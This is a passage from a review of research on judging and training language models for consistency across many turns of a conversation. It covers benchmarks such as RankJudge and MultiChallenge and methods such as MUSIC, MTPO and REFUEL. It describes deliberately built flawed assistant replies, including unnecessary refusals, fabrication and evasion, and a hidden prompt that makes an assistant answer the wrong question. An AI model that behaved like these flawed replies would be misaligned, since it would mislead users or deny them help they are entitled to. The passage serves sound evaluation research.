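3. GPT-5.5 writes a better conversation about the same document. The user creates a similar difficulty, but the assistant handles it well.
4. GPT-5.5 checks that both conversations follow their plans, that only the chosen reply is flawed, and that the document supports every other factual claim.

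Without the third step, an unanswerable question would appear only in the worse conversation, and a judge could learn to reject any conversation containing one without checking how the assistant handled it. The users' questions also differ between the two conversations, so a judge can't find the flaw by comparing the text word for word.

| Flaw | What the assistant does | Final pairs |
|---|---|---|
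| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct claim | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Violates a request the user made early on | 79 |
| Evasion | Gives details but avoids the main point | 108 |
| Disorganization | Buries the answer in a muddled structure | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents something the document doesn't support | 104 |
| Missed clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 103 |
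| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a question the document answers | 140 |

The judge reads both conversations and the definitions of the seven flaws. It has to name the better conversation, the turn containing the flaw, and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. If the worse conversation has three turns, a judge that guesses at random would earn credit 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/42 of the time, or about 2%. If it only had to choose the better conversation, it would be right half the time.

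GPT-5.5 produced 1,200 pairs, of which 821 passed its checks. The researchers dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges had the same result, which left 703. They audited 120 of these, which they describe as a random sample, and dropped 17 with doubtful labels. They also dropped the 34 hardest of the rest, which left 652. At the rate found in the audit, the 583 unaudited pairs would include about 83 with doubtful labels, so about 50 would remain even if all 34 of the hardest pairs were doubtful.

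### Which judges find which flaws?

*RankJudge* uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rate judges and pairs on the same scale. A judge with rating R succeeds on a pair of difficulty D with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

The 21 judges range from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b. Fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest flaws to identify, with a median difficulty of 849 each. Missed clarifications were the hardest, at 1525, followed by disorganization at 1475. The formula gives these probabilities of success on pairs of median difficulty:

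| Judge | Rating | Fabricated answer | Missed clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Self-contradictions and forgotten instructions were of intermediate difficulty. The researchers discarded the hardest pairs, which included only 4 of the 92 remaining self-contradictions and 1 of 80 forgotten instructions, compared with 23 of 126 missed clarifications. But self-contradictions separated strong judges from weak ones well. On 94 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed GPT-5.5's checks, at least one judge succeeded and at least one failed.

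Weak judges often mislabelled contradictions and other flaws as evasion. The worst of them overused that label by 41.6 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used every label within 2 points of its correct share. The ranking of judges barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.97) when they only had to identify the better conversation and the flawed turn. Trouble classifying flaws therefore can't fully explain the weakest judges' poor performance, though the researchers suggest it is a bigger problem for them than detecting flaws.

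Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The researchers read through its mistakes and tried four new prompts, three of which included the rule that a contradiction counts even if it concerns a side remark. None of the four brought Opus 4.7 up to the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. One possible reason for its lower accuracy is that it sets its own thinking length and used only 549 tokens per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But more text didn't guarantee better judgement, since several middling judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

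Disorganization, the flaw closest to what Wang and colleagues call incoherence, was also hard to create. GPT-5.5 rejected 130 of the 174 disorganized conversations it had planned, often because the reply meant to be muddled was clear enough. It rejected only 14 of 131 contradictions at the same stage. Disorganization, like relevance in the ABC-Eval ratings, is more a matter of degree than contradiction is.

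The benchmark's printed examples have only three turns, so success on it doesn't show that a judge could connect turn 3 with turn 40 in a long conversation. The benchmark also doesn't directly test whether judges accept honest corrections. GPT-5.5's instructions for the better conversation allow the assistant to change its position if it explains why, but the definition of self-contradiction given to judges has no such exception.

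### When the judge also wrote the test

GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges, but it had also written and checked the conversations. *RankJudge* tested whether this helped by ranking the judges again on 107 pairs from a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

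The researchers call this self-preference, which usually means favouring one's own writing over someone else's. That can't explain the result here, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model detects the kind of flaw it would write itself. GPT-5.5, for example, may apply the same criteria for evasiveness when writing an evasive answer as when looking for one.

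The exact ranks are uncertain because there were only 107 pairs, but both models' ranks moved in the direction this explanation predicts. Developers who use the same model to write test conversations and judge them will probably overestimate its ability as a judge. They can check for this by having a second model write some of the test conversations, as in this study.

### Choosing between conversations or scoring them

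A judge can also score conversations one at a time, which is necessary when there is no second version to compare. *RankJudge* tested this on a sample of 100 pairs, with the same 21 judges scoring each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The resulting ranking of judges was similar but not identical to the one from direct comparisons (rank correlation 0.81).

The judges also differed in how much they lowered their scores for flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges the difference was less than 1 point, although the instructions reserved scores of 7 or more for conversations without a real flaw. A judge can rank a pair correctly by giving the good conversation 8.2 and the flawed one 7.8, but a reader who saw only the 7.8 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

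Direct comparison makes the task easier in another way, because the judge's prompt specifies that the worse conversation contains exactly one bad reply. A judge monitoring ordinary chats doesn't have that information, so its false alarms could outnumber the real faults it finds, as DECODE's did. A high score for comparing pairs doesn't show how often a judge would criticize a flawless conversation.

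Scores and comparisons from the same judge can also conflict. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, Wang and colleagues had judges score single answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods disagreed on 23.3% of the pairs, including cases where the judge preferred one of two answers it had scored equally. When the same judge assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, its average conflict rate was 52.2%.

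Part of the problem is that whole-number scores discard information. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the judge assigns a probability of about 62% to a score of 3 and about 38% to a score of 4. Reporting only the most likely score gives 3, but the probability-weighted average is about 3.38, which distinguishes this answer from one that is almost certainly a 3. When they had the judge use a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and took the weighted average, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for general quality and from 52.2% to 41.5% for the three separate qualities. But a judge that contradicts itself less can still miss a mistake, for example if it never checks the runner's timetable against the earlier advice.

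### Writing a separate question for each conversation

Another approach is to ask the judge a much more specific question. *MultiChallenge* (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep following instructions, use information the user gave earlier, edit successive versions of a text correctly, and stay consistent with their own statements. Each test conversation has its own rubric for what a good final reply must do.

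In the runner's case, a general question such as "Is this reply consistent with the conversation?" could become "Does the timetable have at most three runs, with a rest day after each?" To answer the general question, a judge must find the relevant advice, decide whether it still applies and compare it with the timetable. Whoever writes the specific question has already done the first two steps, so the judge only has to check the timetable and answer yes or no. *MultiChallenge* reports "fair agreement" between its judge and experienced human raters.

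The best model at the benchmark's launch in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. In a later update, Scale Labs, which maintains the benchmark, reported 65.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.41% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 58.97% for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. Models still found it difficult to edit successive versions, with a best score of 57.50%. By April 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed a top overall score of 71.4%, though it didn't yet include the newest models. The Scale Labs update also introduced a better judge and less subjective tasks, so the rise in scores since launch doesn't measure only the models' progress.

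Specific questions work well for a benchmark, because researchers can write one for each conversation and reuse it for every new model. But these questions detect only the faults that their writer anticipated. A timetable with three well-spaced runs would pass the question above even if the assistant added that the runner has never had a knee injury. The question would also become wrong if her physiotherapist cleared her to run five days a week.

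For ordinary chats, a language model could write the questions as the conversation goes on, adding one whenever the assistant gives advice or the user sets a condition, and revising it when circumstances change. Any gaps or errors in the model's record of the conversation would carry over into its questions. In the VISTA experiments, GPT-5 was far less accurate at finding contradictions when it saw only extracted claims than when it saw the full text, so the judge should see the whole conversation as well as the questions.

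## Can new preference data capture quality across turns?

Having people carefully compare 10,000 pairs of conversations could cost more than $100,000, and model judges still miss some faults. Developers can avoid the judging by deliberately making one conversation in each pair worse, since they then already know which should win. Li and colleagues generated about 31,000 pairs this way with a method called MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast). Guiding a chatbot with a reward model trained on these pairs improved its conversations. But they didn't prompt for contradictions when making one side worse, so the improvement may have little to do with consistency.

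### How MUSIC works

The method starts from an existing preference dataset, in this case Skywork 80K, and uses language models to play both the user and the assistant. Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both roles. Each new pair takes six steps:

1. Pick a conversation from the dataset, draw a random number h between 1 and its number of turns, and keep the first h turns.
2. Make two copies of this beginning, one for the preferred side and one for the rejected side.
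3. In each copy, have the simulated user read the conversation so far and ask another question.
4. On the preferred side, have the assistant answer normally.
5. On the rejected side, give the assistant a hidden prompt. It tells the assistant to invent a question that is closely related to the user's but different in meaning, and to write a good answer to the invented question that is a bad answer to the real one.
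6. Add the user's real question and the answer to each copy, discard the hidden prompt and the invented question, and go back to step 3, for up to five turns.

If the shared beginning were the runner's first turn, the two sides might continue like this:

| | Preferred side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | How many days a week should I run? | How many days a week should I run? |
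| Hidden question | None | How long should each run last? |
| Answer | Three at most, with a rest day after each run. | About 25 minutes, slowly enough to talk. |
| User's next question | Which shoes should I buy? | But how many days a week? |
| Hidden question | None | Which days are the parks quietest? |
| Answer | A cushioned pair that you have tried on. | Tuesdays and Thursdays, usually. |

Li and colleagues started only from conversations of at most five turns and discarded any longer than 2,048 tokens, the maximum input length in training. This left about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 new ones. They trained one reward model on the original pairs and another on both kinds. Both models were versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, trained with the standard Bradley-Terry formula applied to the scores of two whole conversations instead of two replies.

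### What improved

Li and colleagues tested the two reward models using best-of-N selection in simulated three-turn conversations. At each turn, Gemma wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model chose one. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and then judged which reward model had produced the better conversation. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, to cancel out any preference for the conversation that came first.

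Gemini preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained reward model, whether the opening prompts came from HH-RLHF or from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

The two reward models were also tested on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn benchmark in which a reward model should score the better of two replies higher.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy with original pairs | Accuracy with original and MUSIC pairs |
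|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Harder chat | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Safety | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 78.6% | 82.5% |
| Overall | 85.7% | 87.2% |

The new pairs therefore did no harm on single replies, which is mainly what this test was meant to check. More than 60% of the overall gain came from reasoning, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suggest that well-structured dialogues may help a reward model assess reasoning steps. The pairs may also train a reward model to check whether an answer addresses the exact question, since a wrong solution often solves a slightly different problem.

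### What the pairs can teach

The rejected assistant in the example lacks local coherence, because each answer fails to address the question just before it, but it doesn't contradict itself. The runner's original timetable has the opposite fault. Li and colleagues write that a degraded reply could be inconsistent with previous turns or break a constraint. An invented question may sometimes have that effect by dropping a condition the user set, but the prompt calls only for an answer to a different question.

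Unlike final-reply comparisons, these pairs have a different history on each side, so they could teach a reward model which history is better. In practice, a reward model can predict the labels without reading the history, because every simulated reply on the rejected side is supposed to be off target, including the last one. For example, a reward model that subtracts 3 points if the last reply misses the last question, and ignores everything earlier, would rank all such pairs correctly. Adding a bonus for bad histories would make it rank pairs incorrectly only if the bonus were more than 3 points. Putting the bad reply in one randomly chosen turn, as *RankJudge* does, would remove this shortcut.

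A reward model may also learn other shortcuts. The assistant on the rejected side receives a different prompt and writes an invented question before its answer, which could affect the answer's length or style. The simulated user may also complain or repeat a question after an off-target reply. A reward model could then learn to recognize frustrated users, which might be useful but wouldn't help detect a contradiction that the user hasn't noticed.

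### What the test leaves open

In the best-of-N test, the candidates at each turn share the same history, so the test doesn't check whether the reward model can compare whole conversations. A direct test would give the reward model two finished conversations that differ in an early turn.

Another weakness is that the judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but don't mention coherence or consistency. Gemini must also decide which assistant better follows the user's instructions, so it might penalize a forgotten request, but it isn't told to compare a reply with the assistant's earlier claims. The list does include relevance, which is what the hidden prompt damages. Li and colleagues took the choice of opening prompts from *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), which describes a training method for multi-turn conversations. For the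 HH-RLHF prompts, that paper's judge, GPT-4, had the even broader task of saying which dialogue was "more helpful".

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the results. The reward model may therefore have learned Gemini's particular standard for off-target answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulators and judges can introduce biases, and suggest having people check the results. They also note that the effect on much longer conversations is unknown.

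Another problem with comparing the two reward models is that one had 31,000 more training pairs. Li and colleagues trained both for 2,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, so the model with only the original data would have trained on each pair about 2.2 times, and the other about 1.5 times. They recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), so more varied data could explain part of the improvement. They did not train a third reward model on 31,000 additional pairs that differ only in the last reply, so the experiment can't show that differences across several turns caused the improvement.

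### Adding turns but comparing last replies

Another project, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), improved multi-turn replies without using such differences. It first built a benchmark, TurnWiseEval, to measure how much worse a model's answer gets when a conversation comes before the question. The benchmark takes questions from AlpacaEval, a popular single-turn test, and puts related questions and answers before them, for a total of up to eight user messages. In one conversation, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports. After the assistant answers, the user asks it to describe the winning play in a championship game as a commentator would.

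GPT-4 wrote all the earlier answers, so every model receives the same history and writes only the last reply. GPT-4.1 then compares that reply with a second answer to the same question, asked without the earlier turns. In the "Absolute" version of the benchmark, that second answer comes from GPT-4. In the "Self" version, it comes from the model under test, so a win rate below 50% means the model usually answers better without the conversation.

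| Model | AlpacaEval (question alone) | Absolute | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B won more than half of the comparisons between its answers in a conversation and its own single-turn answers. The Self score, which measures this, and the Absolute score, which compares a model with GPT-4, sometimes give different results. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better against GPT-4 with a conversation than without one, yet lost to its own single-turn answers about 60% of the time. Length may be one reason. The Absolute score corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers, but the Self score is a plain win rate, so a model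 that writes more briefly in the middle of a conversation could lose points.

Every question in TurnWiseEval makes sense on its own, which keeps the comparison fair but limits what the benchmark measures. A model that ignored the earlier turns would win about 50% of the comparisons with itself, a higher rate than nine of the ten models achieved. The judge is instructed to assess the quality and relevance of the answers, not their agreement with anything said earlier. When Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4's earlier answers with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Self scores of their own trained models changed by at most two points. The benchmark therefore measures whether a conversation distracts a model, and provides little evidence about whether the model would remember the runner's knee.

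### Training with TurnWiseData

TurnWiseData applies the same idea to training. GPT-4.1 reads a real user's prompt and writes other messages the user might have sent before it. Some are paraphrases of the prompt, imitating a user who wants another attempt, and others are related questions. These messages go before the original prompt, and a model answers them in order. GPT-4.1 writes each message separately, without seeing the answers to the others. This avoids the cost of simulating a user turn by turn and prevents the conversation from drifting.

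The original prompt stays at the end, so a developer can still use ordinary preference pairs. A strong model, such as GPT-4.1, writes the preferred last reply, and a weak one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes the rejected one. In the runner's case, the method might add questions about shoes and breathing before her request for a timetable, then compare a good timetable with a poor one. The conversation history is longer, but the comparison is still between final replies.

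Graf and colleagues added such pairs to the preference data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained the model with DPO. They also used conversations generated through self-talk, in which a language model plays a user who changes an instruction, asks for clarification or builds on an answer.

| Preference data for Olmo 3 7B | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
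| Original pairs | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| With 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 43.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| With 10,000 from TurnWiseData and self-talk | 44.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| With 20,000 from TurnWiseData and self-talk | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 |

With 20,000 added conversations, the Self score rose from 35.0 to 44.2, while scores on single-turn tests of instruction-following and general knowledge barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations raised the Self score more, from 30.1 to 42.9, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.7% on the instruction-following test and from 66.7% to 61.4% on the knowledge test. Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning depends more than preference training on the quality of the model that wrote the data, and they recommend either preference training or using a strong model to generate the data.

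Some of the gain came from the additional chat data rather than from longer histories. In a separate test, Graf and colleagues shortened the added conversations to a single turn and repeated the DPO training. The Self score still rose from 35.0 to 38.9. It reached 41.6 with up to two turns, 42.9 with up to four and 40.9 with up to eight. Single-turn data thus produced about two thirds of the improvement from conversations of up to eight turns. The differences among the longer versions are hard to interpret because each score comes from one evaluation run.

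These results weaken the case for the claim in *MUSIC* that contrasts spanning several turns are "critical". *MUSIC* both adds many longer conversations to the mostly single-turn Skywork dataset and makes the two sides differ over several turns. Graf and colleagues improved a model's replies with only the first change. Their result doesn't refute the claim, since they trained a chatbot and measured its last reply, while Li and colleagues trained a reward model. But longer histories alone, or just more data, may explain part of what *MUSIC* achieved.

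### Planning the user's messages first

Developers can also prepare a model for long conversations through supervised fine-tuning. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many existing collections of conversations are poor training examples because the topic wanders. When a language model improvises the user's next message after each reply, nothing keeps the conversation focused on a purpose.

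They address this by planning the user's side in advance. They defined nine kinds of conversation, including problem-solving, education and health advice, each with one or more patterns for how it should progress. A health consultation, for example, might move from diagnosing a problem to improving the solution. For each kind, they generated about 100 scenarios. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote all the user's messages for a conversation, followed by all the assistant's replies in a single pass. This produced about 15,000 conversations averaging 15 messages each.

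Writing the replies together lets the model take later questions into account. It could advise the runner to go out three days a week with her later request for a timetable already available. A chatbot in use doesn't have access to future questions, so it has to learn from these examples to give advice that it can keep to. The user's messages are also planned in advance, so the user never objects to a particular reply or points out a mistake in it. The data therefore contain few examples of correcting errors or resisting pressure.

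Chen and colleagues trained three base models on ConsistentChat and on similar amounts of data from four other collections. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct then scored the resulting models out of 10 for "chat consistency". In the test conversations, the models played fantasy characters or led a user towards a topic such as music or food.

| Base model | Before training | Best other dataset | ConsistentChat |
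|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.36 | 7.10 | 7.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.87 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.42 | 6.34 | 6.65 |

ConsistentChat had the highest average each time, but it was only 3% to 5% above the best alternative. The 20–30% improvement in the paper's abstract fits the comparison with the weakest of the four datasets. Qwen's own chat version of the 7B model scored 7.63 on the same tests, higher than the version trained on ConsistentChat.

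One of the two judges, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, had also generated the ConsistentChat training data. But the LLaMA judge also scored the ConsistentChat model above its best rival in five of six comparisons, so favouritism by Qwen is unlikely to explain the whole result. The exception was Mistral on the fantasy characters, where Qwen scored the ConsistentChat version higher than the one trained on ShareGPT (6.62 against 6.33) and LLaMA scored it lower (6.21 against 6.71).

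It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from planning. Training on ConsistentChat raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 49.8 to 65.0 and on a programming test from 57.9 to 77.4, so the data also improved abilities other than consistency. These gains may come from training on replies by a capable 72B model. Having the same model answer the same questions one turn at a time would isolate the benefit of writing all the replies together.

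The experiment that motivated the dataset has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B separately on three sets of about 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, chosen for high consistency, for low consistency or at random. The resulting models had average consistency scores of 6.70, 5.33 and 6.55, so avoiding the worst conversations mattered far more than selecting the best. But the model trained on inconsistent conversations also scored lower on single-turn tasks, at 6.60 against 8.04 for the high-consistency model, so those conversations were probably worse in other ways too.

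To measure the consistency of its data, ConsistentChat reports how similar in meaning the user's messages within a conversation are. This detects changes of topic but can miss contradictions, because "run three days a week" and "run five days a week" are also very similar in meaning. ConsistentChat is best seen as a way to reduce topic drift, and it provides little evidence about contradictions.

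### An experiment to separate the causes

To test whether differences across turns help, researchers could train each reward model on the same 73,000 original pairs plus 31,000 new pairs of one of four types. The same language model would write all the new pairs, using the same hidden prompt to produce off-target replies.

| Added pairs | What the two sides share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
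| Short pairs | A single question | The only reply |
| Last-reply pairs | A history of several turns | The last reply |
| Early-fault pairs | The user's messages and all replies but one | One reply before the last |
| MUSIC pairs | The beginning | Every simulated reply |

If last-reply pairs worked better than short pairs, that would mean longer histories help by themselves. Early-fault pairs and last-reply pairs each contain one bad reply in a long conversation, so comparing them would show whether putting the fault before the last turn helps. MUSIC pairs contain several bad replies, which makes the two conversations in each pair easier to tell apart. If MUSIC pairs did better than last-reply pairs, the reason could be the larger number of faults, their spread over several turns, or both.

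Early-fault pairs require user messages that still make sense after a bad reply. Researchers could write these with the methods from TurnWiseData or ConsistentChat, in which user messages don't depend on the assistant's answers. They could then replace one reply and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

The same technique could produce contradictions. Suppose the runner asks whether to train before or after work, then asks about shoes, and finally asks for a timetable. The assistant can recommend mornings or evenings, and the timetable can use either. Combining these choices gives four conversations, two consistent and two contradictory. Pairing each consistent conversation with each contradictory one gives four useful pairs.

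| Preferred conversation | Rejected conversation |
|---|---|
| Advises mornings, schedules mornings | Advises mornings, schedules evenings |
| Advises mornings, schedules mornings | Advises evenings, schedules mornings |
| Advises evenings, schedules evenings | Advises evenings, schedules mornings |
| Advises evenings, schedules evenings | Advises mornings, schedules evenings |

Each piece of advice and each timetable appears twice on the winning side and twice on the losing side. A reward model that scored every reply separately and added the scores could therefore get at most two of the four pairs right. To do better, it would have to compare the timetable with the advice. The data should also include legitimate revisions. If the runner says her new job starts at 6 a.m., the conversation in which the assistant acknowledges this and moves her runs to the evening should win. Without such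 examples, the reward model could learn to penalize every change of advice.

Researchers should run at least three tests on every reward model. The first is a best-of-N test like the one in *MUSIC*, with a judge from a different model family and people checking some of its choices. With 1,000 conversations, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so detecting smaller differences would require more conversations. The second test should pair finished conversations with versions that contain a single fault, at varying distances from the end, and measure how often the reward model scores the flawless version higher. The third is to repeat the training with several random seeds, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that otherwise similar reward models often choose different replies.

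The remaining test should use conversations written independently of the training data. MultiChallenge is a good candidate because it covers both dropped instructions and self-contradiction. According to Scale Labs, software drafted the conversations, and trained people edited them and checked that they were realistic. A conversation was included only if at least three of six leading models failed on it. The reward model would choose among several candidate final replies, and its choice would be checked using the benchmark's specific questions. If training on contradictory pairs improved accuracy on similar artificial pairs but not on MultiChallenge, the reward model would probably have learned to recognize how the pairs were made, much as one version of the DECODE detector learned the style of deliberately written contradictions.

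## Can a model be trained on the outcome of the whole conversation?

A model can hold its own conversations and learn from how they turn out, instead of learning from pairs that another model has written. A single score for a twenty-turn conversation doesn't show which replies made it go well or badly, so the training method has to divide the credit or blame among them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

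### Which reply was to blame?

The simplest solution is to give every reply the score of its whole conversation and rely on averaging. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, scores several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average. Suppose an assistant talks to the runner four times. In three conversations it keeps to three runs a week, and each conversation scores 8. In the fourth it schedules five runs, and the conversation scores 0. The average is 6, so training pushes every reply in the first three conversations up by 2 and every reply in the fourth down by 6. If the assistant recommended cushioned shoes in all four, the three increases and one decrease for that advice cancel out, while the five-run schedule appears only in the fourth conversation and is only pushed down.

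Real conversations rarely cancel out so neatly, because the assistant words its advice differently each time and every extra turn adds more variation. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, point out that relying on a single final reward slows training for agents that use software tools. It also wastes computing time, because the model has to finish attempts that an early error has already spoiled.

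Many methods therefore train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the conversation so far. If the prediction drops from 7 to 2 when the timetable appears, the method attributes the low score to the timetable rather than to the advice about shoes. But a critic can be as large as the language model, and its predictions may be wrong.

### Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

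*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* describes multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which uses a critic of this kind. The current model generates two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other.

MTPO doesn't score conversations individually, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption that one score for each conversation is enough to predict which one people will choose. That assumption would fail if judges preferred a friendly coach to a strict one, a strict one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a friendly one, because no three scores can produce that cycle. MTPO repeatedly compares the model with itself to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time (a Nash equilibrium).

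Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model, a reply's value is the probability that the finished conversation beats another that starts from the same opening message. The other conversation can have a different history. If the assistant has already given the runner a contradictory timetable, even its best next reply has a low value when conversations without the contradiction usually win. The critic can then attribute the low value to the timetable, which it couldn't do if only final replies were compared.

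The training rule is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × value)

Here η is the step size and α controls how strongly the rule pulls the model back towards the original. With η = 1, a reply with a value of 0.7 gains a factor of exp(0.2), or about 1.22, over a reply with a value of 0.5. The paper proves that the rule approaches the equilibrium if the probabilities for each history can be adjusted separately. A neural network doesn't meet this condition because it shares its weights across all histories, and the experiments also left out one stabilizing term.

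In the main experiment, Education Dialogue, a teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers a particular way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities. Small T5 language models played both parts. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, using criteria such as clear presentation and encouraging questions. In the single-turn version of the training, Gemini compared two replies by their likely effect on the whole conversation. It also judged the final tests, with 1,000 conversations per comparison. The figures below are for the best variant of MTPO, which compares the model with a blend of its current and original versions.

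| Comparison | Win rate with 770 million parameters | Win rate with 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against whole-conversation RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93.1% or 95.1% |

The last cell has two values because the paper's entries for the two directions don't add up to 100%.

For the smaller model, replacing single-turn labels with whole-conversation labels made little difference when the method was still RLHF with a reward model. Most of MTPO's advantage came from using a preference model and self-comparison. For the larger model, the change in labels made a large difference.

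The researchers also tried a stronger single-turn method, which continued the conversation after each of two replies and labelled the reply that led to the better conversation as preferred. A different judge, Flan-T5, still preferred MTPO in 63.4% of comparisons. One explanation the researchers give is that these labels become outdated as training changes how the model would continue the conversation.

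The method can also learn a strategy that looks bad at first. In a second test, a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, which can involve asking too much at the start. MTPO, trained on preference data, reached an average price score of 58.6, about the same as reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4). But neither test measured consistency. Gemini's criteria for a good lesson don't mention contradictions, so a teacher who changed a fact halfway through might still win.

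### Branching from a shared history

*Regressing the Relative Future* introduces REFUEL, a method that avoids the critic by comparing two continuations of the same conversation. The current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two replies, and finishes the conversation separately after each one. A reward model then scores both complete conversations.

Let h be the shared history and Q(h, y) the average final score if the assistant gives reply y and the current model then continues. Any one conversation may score above or below this average, because the user's later messages and the model's later replies vary. The score after reply A is therefore Q(h, A) plus some noise that averages zero, and likewise for B. Subtracting gives

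score after A − score after B = Q(h, A) − Q(h, B) + (noise A − noise B)

The noise still averages zero, so the difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of how much better A is than B in the long run. Suppose A advises the runner to run at most three times a week, and B tells her to run whenever she likes. Conversations after A score 8 on average, and conversations after B score 6. In a single pair, A might score 7 and B 9 because her later questions were harder after A, but over many pairs the average difference approaches 2.

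REFUEL turns this difference directly into a training target. The ideal update multiplies each reply's current probability by exp(ηQ(h, y)) and divides by a number Z(h) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting one reply from the other removes Z(h), just as the history's own term drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

(1/η) × [ln(new(A) / current(A)) − ln(new(B) / current(B))] = Q(h, A) − Q(h, B)

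The software uses least squares to adjust the model so that the left side matches the observed score difference as closely as possible. The best least-squares prediction of a noisy quantity is its average, so the model can learn the long-run difference without a separate network to predict it. With η = 0.5 and a difference of 2, the odds of A relative to B rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7.

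REFUEL differs from ordinary training in two ways. It uses conversation histories that the current model has produced, and it trains on replies at any turn, taking into account how they affect the rest of the conversation. The researchers tested each change separately, starting with Llama-3-8B and using the same update rule. GPT-4 compared the trained models' conversations with the original model's.

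| Histories | Replies trained | Average win rate over five turns | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last only | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| From the dataset | Any turn | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| The model's own | Last only | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| The model's own | Any turn (REFUEL) | 56.6% | 58.6% |

Each change helped by a similar amount on average. By turn 5, however, training only on last replies worked almost as well, provided the model was trained with its own histories. With 500 test conversations, the win rate at any single turn has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

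REFUEL's model also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at turns 4 and 5, though the larger model won more often on average (61.2% against 56.6%). At the first turn, REFUEL scored 55.2%, below the 60.0% of the simplest method in the table. Improving later replies may therefore make the first one somewhat worse.

The derivation works for any score, and REFUEL used an existing reward model. The choice of score matters because the two conversations have different histories by the time they end. A reward model trained only on comparisons of final replies can add an arbitrary amount to the score for each history, and in REFUEL those amounts no longer cancel. The method would then carry these arbitrary differences back to earlier turns.

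### Training on the turns that matter

Direct preference optimization can also compare whole conversations, but it then lowers the probability of every reply in the losing conversation, including the good ones. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose training on a segment of several turns instead. They used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which two characters have private goals. In one situation, Isabelle wants Amara to come camping, while Amara would rather stay in the city.

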